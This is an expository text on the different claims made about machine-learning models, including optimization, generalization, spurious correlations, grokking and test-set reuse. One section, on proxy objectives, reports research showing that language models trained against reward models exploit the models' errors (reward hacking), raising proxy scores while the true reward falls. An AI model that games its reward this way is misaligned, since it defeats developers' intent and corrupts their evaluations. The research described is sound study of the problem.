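# Eight Claims About Learned Models: Optimization, Generalization, Distribution Shift, Transfer, Robustness, Calibration, Emergence and Extrapolation

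## Eight claims and one small example

A learned model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, have been adjusted by a computer to fit examples. To make a spam filter, for instance, a training program changes the parameters step by step until the function's outputs are close to the labels people have given to old e-mails. Nobody writes down a rule for telling spam from ordinary mail. Language models are trained in much the same way, except that the correct answer is the next word of a text instead of a label given by a person.

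People make at least eight different claims about learned models. They claim that training fitted the model to the data (optimization success), that the model does well on new cases of the same kind (in-distribution generalization), or that it keeps doing well when the data change (performance under distribution shift). They claim that training on one task helps with another (transfer), that the model withstands disturbance (robustness), and that its stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration). They also claim that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack (emergence), and that a model works beyond the range of its training data (extrapolation). The claims sound alike, and it is easy to report evidence for one as evidence for another. A toy problem with three models, small enough to work out by hand, shows how most of the claims differ.

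### Loss, sample average and risk

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic vocabulary with papayas. The input x is a short list of a fruit's features, such as colour and softness. The label y is 1 if the fruit is tasty and 0 if it is not. The training data are a finite list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for fruits that somebody has already tasted. A model f is any function that takes the features and returns a guess at the label.

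A loss, written ℓ(f(x), y), puts a price on each guess. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Averaged over the n training cases, it gives the sample average:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Training lowers or raises a quantity called the training objective, which is often the average loss over the training cases, R̂(f), or something close to it. With the 0-or-1 loss, R̂(f) is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong.

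A buyer of papayas cares about the fruit still on the tree. To talk about it, theorists assume that the training cases came at random from a source, the training distribution P, which fixes how probable each pair of features and label is. The risk is the model's average loss over that whole source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

The E stands for expected value, the average over everything P could produce, with each case weighted by its probability. The two formulas look nearly the same, but one averages over the basket and the other over the whole orchard.

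Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because nobody has data on the whole orchard. But Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that a finished model's success rate on a fresh sample from P is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy over P. If developers use the same cases both to choose the model and to test it, the estimate tends to be too high. They therefore hold out a test set, which they don't use for training or for any choice they make while building the model. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe the usual split into training data for fitting the parameters, validation data for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and test data for the final estimate. Grote and colleagues add that, strictly, a test set can be used only once. With a test set of 1,000 cases, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 95%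 will be within about 1.4 points of that figure 19 times out of 20.

The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives any probability. An input in the support of P can still be missing from the training sample by chance. Two distributions can have the same support but differ greatly in how often each input occurs.

### What each claim ranges over

Optimization success concerns only the training sample, so the claim holds if the training loss is low, even if the model does badly on new cases. In-distribution generalization concerns new cases drawn from P, and R(f) measures it. Performance under distribution shift uses the same formula, but the cases come from a different distribution. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) writes it as the risk under a test distribution that differs from the training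 one. There are endlessly many other distributions, so a claim of this kind is incomplete unless it specifies which one is meant.

A transfer claim involves a second task and compares a model that had the earlier training with one that didn't, to measure how much that training helped. A robustness claim covers a set of changes. Freiesleben and Grote require anyone who makes one to specify what should stay stable, how much it may still move, what may vary, and how far. All the permitted changes then count equally, so a single bad one can make the claim false, even if it is too rare to have much effect on the risk, or expected loss.

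Calibration compares a model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. A well-calibrated model need not be right often. Emergence concerns a series of models of increasing size rather than any single model, and it depends on what the smaller ones gave reason to expect. Extrapolation concerns inputs outside the range of the training data or, when the data are measurements of earlier models, models beyond those already measured. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish extrapolation from distribution shift, which it can resemble, because extrapolation requires the relation between input and label to hold for the new inputs, whereas a shift can also change that relation. They do allow that extrapolation is at most a sub-type of robustness.

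### Cows, camels and three models

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on green pasture, and most of the camels stand in desert. The network learns to classify the photographs by landscape, so it fails on cows at the beach.

Suppose that half the photographs show cows and half show camels, and that each photograph reaches the model as three items:

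- Whether a hump seems to be visible. This points to the right animal 80% of the time, wherever anyone takes the photograph. (Some camels face the camera, and some cows stand in front of a hillock.) It is the core feature.
- Whether the background is green or sandy. In training this points to the right animal 95% of the time. It is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere.
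- A file number, which the camera picks at random from a pool so large that no number ever comes up twice.

For a given animal, hump and background are independent, so a misleading hillock is as common in cow photographs taken on sand as in those taken on grass. The distribution shifts when a new photographer takes pictures of both animals equally often on both backgrounds. The background then agrees with the label 50% of the time and carries no information about it. The toy model in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) also has a spurious attribute that is independent of the label in the "true distribution".

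Three models classify these photographs. The lookup table stores the label for each training photograph's file number and picks a label by coin toss for any other number. The background follower predicts "cow" for a green background and "camel" for sand. The hump follower predicts "camel" when it detects a hump and "cow" otherwise.

| Model | Training sample | New cases, same distribution | After the shift |
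|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table on file numbers | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Follower of the background (spurious) | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Follower of the hump (core) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Every column has a different winner. The arithmetic is short. Out of 1,000 training photographs one expects 760 in which hump and background both point to the right animal (0.80 × 0.95), 190 in which only the background does, 40 in which only the hump does, and 10 in which neither does. The background follower collects 760 + 190 = 950 and the hump follower 760 + 40 = 800. After the shift the four groups hold 400, 100, 400 and 100 photographs, so the background follower drops to 500 and the hump follower still gets 800. (An actual sample would wobble around these figures by a point or so.)

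Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David begin their textbook with a lookup table, a spam filter that memorizes every e-mail a user has marked as spam and checks each new message against that store. Real networks also do better on training data than on test data, though the gap is smaller. According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), deep learning models of its day typically reached 95–100% accuracy on the training data and often 50–80% on test data.

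The background follower is the more worrying model because it scores best on an ordinary test set. A larger test set from the same source would only estimate its 95% accuracy more precisely. Its reliance on the background isn't a training error either. Hump and background disagree in 230 of the 1,000 training photographs, and the background is right in 190 of those (83%). The most accurate rule available on the training distribution therefore always follows the background, regardless of the hump.

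In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analyzed the general form of this problem, with a balanced label and two bits that each agree with it at a set rate. In one of their cases, the stable bit is wrong 25% of the time, and the second bit is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in another. Minimizing the average loss gives a function that uses both bits, but its yes-or-no answer always follows the second bit, which is wrong less often. If that bit instead disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the answers are also wrong 90% of the time.

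Trained networks behave much like this. Arjovsky and colleagues built the same set-up from images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green so that colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% when the correlation between colour and label was reversed. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% after the reversal. Predicting from colour alone would have given 85% in training, so the extra 2.4 points suggest that the network trained on coloured images had also memorized some individual examples.

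A hybrid of the toy models, which combines the shortcut with memory, can hide the problem even better. If the background follower also has a list of the file numbers it gets wrong, it scores 100% on the training sample, 95% on new cases and 50% after the shift. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that large networks tend towards this kind of solution because they usually fit the data with as little memorizing as possible. In the cow-and-camel data, a background rule leaves 50 exceptions per 1,000 to memorize, while a hump rule leaves 200. In one of their experiments, networks sorted celebrity portraits by hair colour, which was correlated with gender, and training gave extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks large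 enough to fit every training case had an error above 60% on their worst group, although their average test error was lower.

In the toy problem, the model relies on the spurious feature because it predicts better. A model can also rely on a spurious feature because it is easier to learn. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network trained on data where the label is determined by whether two input bits differ, and a third bit agrees with the label most of the time. They prove that the network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. If the exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on cases where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as would have been enough to learn the true rule without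 the shortcut. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to averaging in the objective, which can reward a spurious feature, and argues that scaling or simple fine-tuning probably won't easily remove it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar report accuracy separately for the two kinds of case, which gives more information than a single overall figure from the same test set. The background follower is right on 100% of the photographs whose background fits the animal and on 0% of the rest. Weighting those two figures 95 to 5 gives 95%, and weighting them 50 to 50 gives the 50% that it scores after the shift. Somebody could therefore have found the problem using the original test set, but only if they already suspected the background.

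### An adversary, a stated confidence and a second task

An adversary could choose the backgrounds while leaving the animals unchanged. If every cow is photographed on sand and every camel on grass, the background follower's accuracy falls to 0%. This worst case is a drop of 95 points, compared with 45 under the earlier shift. The hump follower's accuracy stays at 80%.

The hump follower is robust to some changes but not others. An adversary who can hide and fake humps also reduces its accuracy to 0%, and a shift to tall grass and bad light, where the hump reading matches the animal only half the time, reduces it to 50%. Resistance to one set of changes is little evidence of resistance to another. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which real classifiers' robustness to adversarial manipulation did not carry over to distribution shift. The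 lookup table's accuracy on new cases stays at 50% whatever anyone does to the hump or the background. Freiesleben and Grote have this sort of model in mind when they write that robustness is only worth analysing once a model generalizes reasonably well under its training conditions.

Suppose each model attaches a confidence to its answers, equal to its accuracy on new cases from the training distribution. The background follower's confidence is 95%, which is exactly right before the shift and 45 points too high after it. The hump follower's confidence is 80%, which is correct both before and after the shift. The lookup table is perfectly calibrated on new cases if its confidence is 50% for every file number it does not hold, but its answers to those cases are useless.

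Accuracy alone understates the harm done by the false confidence. A common loss for probabilities, the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The background follower's loss is 0.05 when it is right and 3.00 when it is wrong. Its risk is about 0.20 before the shift and 1.52 after it. Tossing a coin and stating 50% would give a risk of 0.69. After the shift, the background follower is as accurate as the coin, but its risk is more than twice as high.

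Testing transfer requires a second task. Suppose a new learner must say whether a photograph from after the shift shows a hump, and it sees only the one feature that an old model computed. If that is the hump follower's feature, one labelled photograph is enough to settle whether "yes" goes with the feature or its opposite, and the learner then scores 100%. If it is the background follower's feature, the learner can never do better than 50%. The baseline is a learner that starts from both raw features and assumes that the answer is one of them or its opposite. It needs three labelled photographs on average, so the hump follower's training saves an average of two.

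The choice of photographs affects the result of this test. In the original training distribution, the hump and the background indicate the same animal 77% of the time, because both are correlated with the label. If the second task used photographs from that distribution, the background follower's feature would seem to transfer fairly well.

A real network's failure after the shift shows that its output relies on the spurious feature, but the core feature may still be present further inside the network. Some repair methods assume that it is and retrain only the last layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption had lacked theoretical support. They offer preliminary evidence for it when the share of exceptions is fixed, like the 5% in the photographs. Their network eventually learned the true rule too, in a separate group of units, and kept the shortcut. Such a network could score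 badly after the shift and still be a good starting point for the hump task.

### Emergence and extrapolation

The toy problem cannot test emergence because its three models apply different rules but are all the same size. To claim that an ability emerged, a researcher would have to train a series of models from small to large, find an ability that the smaller ones lack and the larger ones have, and show that the smaller ones' results gave no warning of it. Extrapolation from measured models to larger ones also requires a series of sizes, so the toy problem cannot test that either.

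The example also cannot show extrapolation to new inputs, but for a different reason. Each feature has two values, so there are four combinations, and all four occur in training. The two rarer ones, a hump on grass and no hump on sand, each make up 11.5% of the training photographs. The shift raises each to 25% but creates no new combinations. The photographs after the shift are therefore out-of-distribution, but each matches many training photographs in hump and background. The file numbers don't change this as long as the camera draws them at random from one fixed pool, because a new number is then missing from the sample but still within the support of the training distribution. If the camera had counted upwards instead, every new number would have been larger than any in training, and a model that relied on the numbers would have had to extrapolate.

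A cow in the snow would be a real test, because snow is neither green nor sandy and the background follower's rule does not cover it. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined supports of its training environments, unless it has some simple structure that happens to hold there too. For real photographs, it is hard even to say which images fall outside. Freiesleben and Grote list several candidates for the region that a training set covers, including the data points alone and the smallest convex shape around them, and find no agreement on which is right.

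## Optimization success on the training objective

When developers report that training succeeded, they may mean that the objective reached a low value, that it reached the lowest value possible, or that it expressed what they wanted from the model. A loss curve, which plots training loss against training steps, is direct evidence only of a low value. Suppose a network that sorts images into ten classes starts with a log loss of 2.30, the score of a uniform guess, and its loss falls to 0.20. Training has found better parameters than the initial ones. If the curve then flattens, the loss may be at its minimum, or a badly chosen step size may have stalled training.

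In the cow-and-camel problem, the background follower's log loss before the shift was about 0.20. A model that uses both features could give the same answers but assign them 98.7% confidence when hump and background agree and 82.6% when they disagree. Its loss would be 0.16, the lowest any model restricted to those two features can reach. A model that also reads the file numbers can memorize every label and reach 0, so the "lowest possible" loss depends on which models count as possible. Reaching that loss also doesn't show that the objective was the right one. The model at 0.16 still follows the background, so its accuracy drops just as far after the shift.

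A log loss cannot fall below 0, so a training loss of 0 is the minimum. Large networks often come close to it, but a well-known experiment found that this implies little about how they perform on new cases.

### Perfect scores on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a random class, keeping the network and training settings the same. The random labels are unrelated to the images, so accuracy on new images should be about 10%.

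| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | true | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and started to improve sooner on those than on real photographs with random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues had not retuned the settings for this run and thought tuning would probably raise the figure to 100%.

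The experiment shows that a good fit to the training data does not explain good generalization. The small Inception network fitted its training data perfectly both times, but its accuracy on new images was 85.75% in one case and 9.78% in the other.

It also refutes an explanation based only on the model class's capacity, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. In classical learning theory, if a class has low enough capacity, then given enough data, the training error of every model in it is probably close to that model's risk. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this guarantee cannot apply here. With ten random labels the risk is 90%, so a low-capacity class would have had a training error near 90% too, but the actual training error was about 0. Nor is the part of the class that training reaches small and simple,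 since the same training procedure also found the random-label fits.

Specific measures of capacity fail in the same way. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class can fit random labels of +1 and −1. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so the resulting bound on the risk rules nothing out. Uniform stability applies to the training procedure rather than the class, and measures how much the result changes when one training example is replaced. Its definition doesn't depend on how the labels are distributed, so it can't distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

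The theorems still hold. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that they give conditions for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, and a network can do well on photographs without such a guarantee. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new images declined gradually as the random share grew. The networks had evidently learned the remaining pattern as well as the exceptions, so the experiment does not imply that a network trained on true labels has merely memorized them. Its accuracy on new images may depend on which of the many perfect fits training finds. Zhang and colleagues point out that for linear models, ordinary gradient training finds one with small parameters.

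### Perfect fits that do no harm

Some models fit even noisy labels perfectly and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Textbooks had warned that a model with zero training error has probably overfitted, meaning that it has fitted accidents of the sample.

In a related pattern called double descent, test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model nears a perfect fit, and then falls again. Linear regression shows why this can happen. With fewer parameters than training cases, the model usually can't fit every case. When the two numbers are equal, typically only one setting of the parameters fits, and it has to match every noisy label, even if its predictions swing widely between training points. With more parameters than cases, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient training that starts from zero converges to the one with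 the smallest sum of squared parameters. That solution is often smoother, so the test error can fall again.

Researchers have often demonstrated the effect by deliberately corrupting labels. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels corrupted. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a similar rise and fall during training with 20% noisy labels, in networks wide enough to fit the data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers compare language models of increasing size. Early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect, may partly explain this.

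Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks or requires a new theory. He explains it by a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model class is very flexible but training is biased towards some solutions without ruling any out. His main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalty drives the higher terms to zero when the data lie on a straight line, but the model still uses them to fit data that are pure noise. Wilson demonstrates both results with a polynomial of order 150. He also shows that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the behaviour of networks on partly randomized CIFAR-10 labels.

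He also offers a theorem. Before seeing the data, give every model f in a countable class a weight w(f), so that the weights add up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent training cases, the following then holds for all the models at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(ln(1/w(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If shorter descriptions get more weight, ln(1/w(f)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the model. If a network trained on 50,000 images could be compressed to 1,000 bytes, the theorem would put its risk at most 24 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs at least 166,000 bits or so, about 3.3 per label. The theorem then allows a gap of 107 points, which rules nothing out. So the theorem can distinguish the two kinds of run that capacity could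 not. For a real network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen weights. That is an assumption about the data, though the word "simplicity" can make it look like a general principle. The length of a description also depends on the language used to write it. Wilson's theorem can still certify a particular network after training, but it doesn't explain why photographs let networks find compressible solutions. Wilson answers that real-world data tend to be compressible too. Both sides can agree that training error alone is not enough for a certificate, which also depends on the size of the compressed model.

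Saying that a perfect fit "need not hurt" also does not mean that it never hurts. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) describes experiments in which practical networks fitted noisy data and, as the data grew, their error on two-class problems settled above 0 but below 50%. It calls this tempered overfitting. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved that a perfect fit can do harm even when every label is correct. In their linear regression problem, an adversary may shift inputs in any direction that does not affect the true answer. A penalty on large parameters prevents a perfect fit and reduces the model's reliance on those directions, which lowers the worst-case risk but not the ordinary risk.

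### Grokking

A network can also fit its training data perfectly long before it generalizes. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delay its name. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the structure from the equations, without using digits or numerical order. They trained on a random half of the division table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries and used the rest for validation.

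Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Anyone who had stopped at 10,000 steps would have seen typical overfitting. Validation loss got worse between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it improved.

Power and colleagues chose this run to show how late generalization can begin, and they used no weight decay, a common technique that pulls parameters towards zero. Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. When networks trained on about 25–30% of another table, the products of permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data made the median wait before generalization 40–50% longer. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose more closely together. With weight decay, networks needed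 less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of a network's parameters. Plotted against that size, training loss is shaped like an L and test loss like a U. A network that starts with large parameters can reach low training loss, on the flat part of the L, while its test loss is still high. It generalizes only after its parameters drift to a smaller size. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it on the algorithmic tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

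Power and colleagues trained transformers with only about 400,000 parameters on a small table, going over it many times. Large language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so these experiments are weak evidence about how often a large model will suddenly improve. They also don't justify training indefinitely, because a flat validation curve looks the same whether the network is about to generalize or never will.

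### When the objective is a proxy

Even the lowest possible loss is of little use if the objective doesn't match what the developers want. Objectives are usually proxies, or measurable stand-ins for a goal. Next-word prediction is a proxy, and longer pretraining can lower its loss but still harm later fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answer people will prefer, using their past choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to score highly with the reward model. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

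Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's parameters.

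As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues tracked how far the optimized model had moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers from the optimized model, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

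- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

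Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score one point higher on the proxy are then half a point better on average, so raising the proxy score would still raise the gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the language model will then produce answers longer than any in that data.

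Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalizing divergence, a standard precaution, gave no better gold reward at a given divergence than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments of paired answers in place of the gold reward and found that these methods overoptimize too. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

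In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve:

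gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The best of m random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most about σ · √(2 ln m), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Extra divergence therefore stops helping once K passes roughly ln(pM). The formula predicts a ceiling on the gain but not the fall after the peak, which must come from errors in the proxy.

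In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation between models, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth with ln M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, but √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the trend may partly reflect more varied prompts. They have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

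The gold reward in both studies is itself a model's score. Gao and colleagues regard this as their main limitation, because people's choices can also differ from what they really want. A labeller may prefer an answer that only looks right, and even perfect agreement with the gold model would not reveal that.

### Evidence for a claim of success

To show that training reliably reaches a low loss, developers need to report curves from several random seeds, because a single good curve may be luck. The seed determines things such as the starting parameters and the order of the training cases. Power and colleagues ran most experiments with three seeds and used seven to measure waiting time. Developers should also report failed runs and plot validation loss next to training loss, since the training curve doesn't show grokking or overfitting.

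A claim that the loss is near its minimum needs a comparison with established optimizers, all given the same computing budget and tuning effort. Tuning matters a great deal because a new optimizer can easily beat a baseline with a poor learning rate. In the experiments on permutation tables, the network generalized only when the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude. Even if the new optimizer wins a fair comparison, this only shows that it found the lowest loss so far, unless the loss has a known floor or the problem is simple enough for a proof. Optimizers that perform equally well on training data may also differ on other data. All the methods that Power and colleagues compared reached 100% training accuracy within 10,000 updates, but their validation accuracy differed widely after 100,000 updates.

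Testing whether the objective expressed the intended goal requires a measure of that goal that was not used in training or in deciding when to stop. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy, so their peaks show what a developer could achieve if they knew exactly when to stop. In practice, people might judge new answers without seeing the proxy's scores, using rules set in advance for how to count cheating. A control run with an uninformative reward is also useful, because even random rewards have raised some models' mathematics scores.

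## Generalization to new cases from the same distribution

A network that fits its training data may have learned a pattern that holds for new cases, or it may have memorized the answers. The generalization gap is the risk minus the average loss on the training sample, R(f) − R̂(f). In the cow-and-camel problem, the lookup table has a gap of 50 percentage points, and the background follower and the hump follower have no gap. In-distribution generalization requires a low risk as well as a small gap, because a coin toss also has a gap of about 0.

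### What a test score can support

A held-out score is an unbiased estimate of the risk because the test cases, unlike the training cases, had no influence on the model. If the test cases are independent draws from P, the expected loss on each is R(f), so the expected value of the average loss is also R(f).

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far that average is likely to stray. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n test cases,

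P(|test average − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). The margin is 4.3 percentage points either way with 1,000 cases and 1.4 with 10,000. Because these margins hold for any model accuracy, the 4.3-point margin is wider than it needs to be for a model whose true accuracy is 95%, where 1,000 cases give a margin of 1.4 points.

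Developers often compare many models on one test set. The chance that at least one of k scores misleads is at most k times the chance for a single score, so each model gets only a share δ/k of the permitted error probability δ. The margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) expresses the same rule in terms of the required test-set size. For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, the margin is 2.3 points, less than one point more than for a single model. This margin also applies to the highest-scoring model. If all 1,000 models guess at random between two classes, the highest score will be about 51.6%, which is within 2.3 points of their true accuracy of 50%.

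The rule assumes that the developers fix all 1,000 models before they see any score. Suppose instead that a developer tests the 1,000 random guessers, reverses the answers of every one that scored below 50%, and lets them all vote on each case. The guessers now average about 50.4% on this test set, and voting combines their small advantages. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set but 50% on new cases. The test score is 10 points too high, even though the developer never saw a test label and tested only one more model.

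The simple bound fails because the voting model depends on the test cases through the earlier scores. A valid bound must cover every model those scores could have led to. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which guessers to reverse, and a bound that covers that many models has a margin of 19 points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes the guarantee for models chosen adaptively like this as exponentially worse in the number of models, and as vacuous once that number reaches the number of test cases.

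A fresh test set for every model would restore the guarantee, but 1,000 models at a margin of 2.3 points would then need about 10 million cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that needs fewer cases. It lets analysts check many adaptively chosen hypotheses against one holdout set and provably avoids overfitting to it. Methods of this kind add noise to the answers analysts receive, so each answer reveals less about individual test cases.

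### How a test stops being held out

Ordinary reuse of a holdout set has caused less overfitting than the voting example suggests it could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants repeatedly check their models against one holdout set and the organizers use a second set once, to decide the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

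Researchers have several explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that real models make many of the same mistakes, so picking the best of them rewards luck less than picking the best of several independent guessers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that, in the worst case, the number of test queries needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. People may also limit overfitting by responding to a test score only when a model clearly beats the previous best, which reveals little about the test set.

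That last protection has limits. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that score submissions on several criteria and let users weight them. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically with submissions, the required test set can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as in the general adaptive case. Developers also tune settings directly on test sets, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls common practice.

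A test can overstate a model's accuracy on new cases even if a developer uses it only once. If 10% of the test cases have near-duplicates in the training data, a model that gets all of those right and 80% of the others will score 82%. Near-duplicates belong in a test if they will also occur in use. Spammers send the same message thousands of times, so a test for a spam filter should include repeats at the rate at which they will arrive. Repeats are a problem when they result only from how somebody assembled the data.

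A similar problem arises when cases from one person appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 100 patients, half of whom are ill, and randomly assigns 80% of the scans to training. The chance that a given test scan has no other scan from the same patient in training is below one in a million. A model that identifies each patient by anatomy and has memorized the diagnosis will score 100% on the test and 50% on new patients. The same can happen with texts if a model identifies authors by their writing style. Keeping everything from one patient or author on the same side of the split prevents this, and is unnecessary only if the model will be used solely on people in its training data.

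Grouping also affects the margin of error, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent cases. If a model tends to get all ten scans of a patient right or all ten wrong, then 1,000 test scans from 100 new patients count as only about 100 independent cases. The margin is then 13.6 percentage points instead of 4.3.

Contamination is the most direct failure, since the test cases are in the training data. Language model developers have difficulty avoiding it because they gather text from much of the public web, including pages where people have posted benchmark problems and solutions. A larger test set from the same public source would not help.

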